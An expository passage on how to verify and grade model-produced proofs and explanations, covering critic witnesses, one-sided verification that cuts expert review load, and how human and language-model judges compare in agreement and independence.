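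Evidence that someone can check locally removes more of the circularity. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an answer counts as correct if no critic can prove a specific error in it within a fixed budget. The critic must supply a "witness", such as a counterexample to a lemma or a faulty line of algebra, which a person can often check without following the rest of a 50-page proof. A valid witness shows that the answer is wrong, but an answer may survive only because its critics were weak. Missing arguments are also harder to handle this way, as they are with audits and counterexamples.

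The researchers tried this with eight models and 352 mathematics questions, and the human judging took about 90 hours. Parts of the procedure still depend on models judging models. If all the models on a panel agree about a claimed error, their verdict stands and no person reviews it, although Kohli's results suggest that some unanimous verdicts will be wrong. The human judges could use language models to help understand a problem. The researchers also treated GPT-5.4's judgments as the truth when estimating how reliable the critics were. Formal proof checkers don't fully escape the problem either, since someone must confirm that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original problem.

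Expert time is the scarcest resource here, so it matters which cases experts see. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes a system that rejects bad solutions before they reach an expert. One component searches the whole solution and smaller pieces of it for possible errors. Another examines each proposed error and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. A single confirmed error is enough to reject. The number of solutions that experts must review for each valid one they receive is:

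Reviews per valid solution = 1 + [(1 − p) × (1 − TNR)] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid, and FNR is the share of valid solutions that the system wrongly rejects. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 solutions are valid and that the system may lose 5% of those. The rejection rates that gpt-oss-120b achieved on problems from the Putnam competition would then lead to these workloads:

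| Method | Invalid solutions rejected | Invalid solutions left to review | Reviews per valid solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 judgments | 38.4% | 585 | 13.3 |
| Separate search and check | 70.4% | 281 | 6.9 |
| The same, with a trained checker | 89.6% | 99 | 3.1 |

These savings are large but smaller on research-level problems, where the trained system rejected 62.3% of invalid solutions and voting rejected 35.9%. The researchers also chose the cut-off using valid solutions from the test itself, which makes the results somewhat optimistic. In practice, someone would need a set of solutions already known to be valid to choose it.

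For grading explanations, the bigger problem is that rejecting an invalid solution counts as a success even if the flaw is invented. Experts never see the rejected solutions, so they would not catch invented flaws or valid proofs rejected because of a false complaint. Having experts read the system's error reports was more informative. The system reported mistakes in each of 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and experts confirmed them, although the papers' main conclusions still held after correction.

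Someone measuring a critic's wrong-reason share could use expert time in a similar way, on individual explanations. Some of the sample should be random, because sending experts only the explanations that model graders disagree about would miss every error the graders share. Statistical corrections can't replace much of this work. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

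### People in the grader's place

People could do all the grading instead of a model, but they too have to be competent and can share blind spots. Krumdick and colleagues had three analysts grade each answer with the same written reference, and the analysts were unanimous only 54% of the time. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no consensus or agreed that they weren't sure.

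*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three human examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 explained that the candidate had left out the decisive provision of the law. Three language models identified the same omission and gave the essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models agreed with each other much better than the examiners did, but that doesn't make 5.5 the right mark, because somebody still has to set the standard for how many marks an omission should lose.

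An error detector can also look better or worse depending on which kind of expert settles the disputed cases in the reference. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of factual errors in medical text, had medical experts settle them for one reference set and fact checkers for another. The medical experts may have drawn on clinical experience that published sources don't contain.

People can offer some independence from the models. By Kohli's measure, human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favours people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most human annotators gave. People also lose some of their independence if they read a model's account of an error before forming their own, as Kong and colleagues' annotators could, or ask a model for help, as Marro and colleagues allowed.
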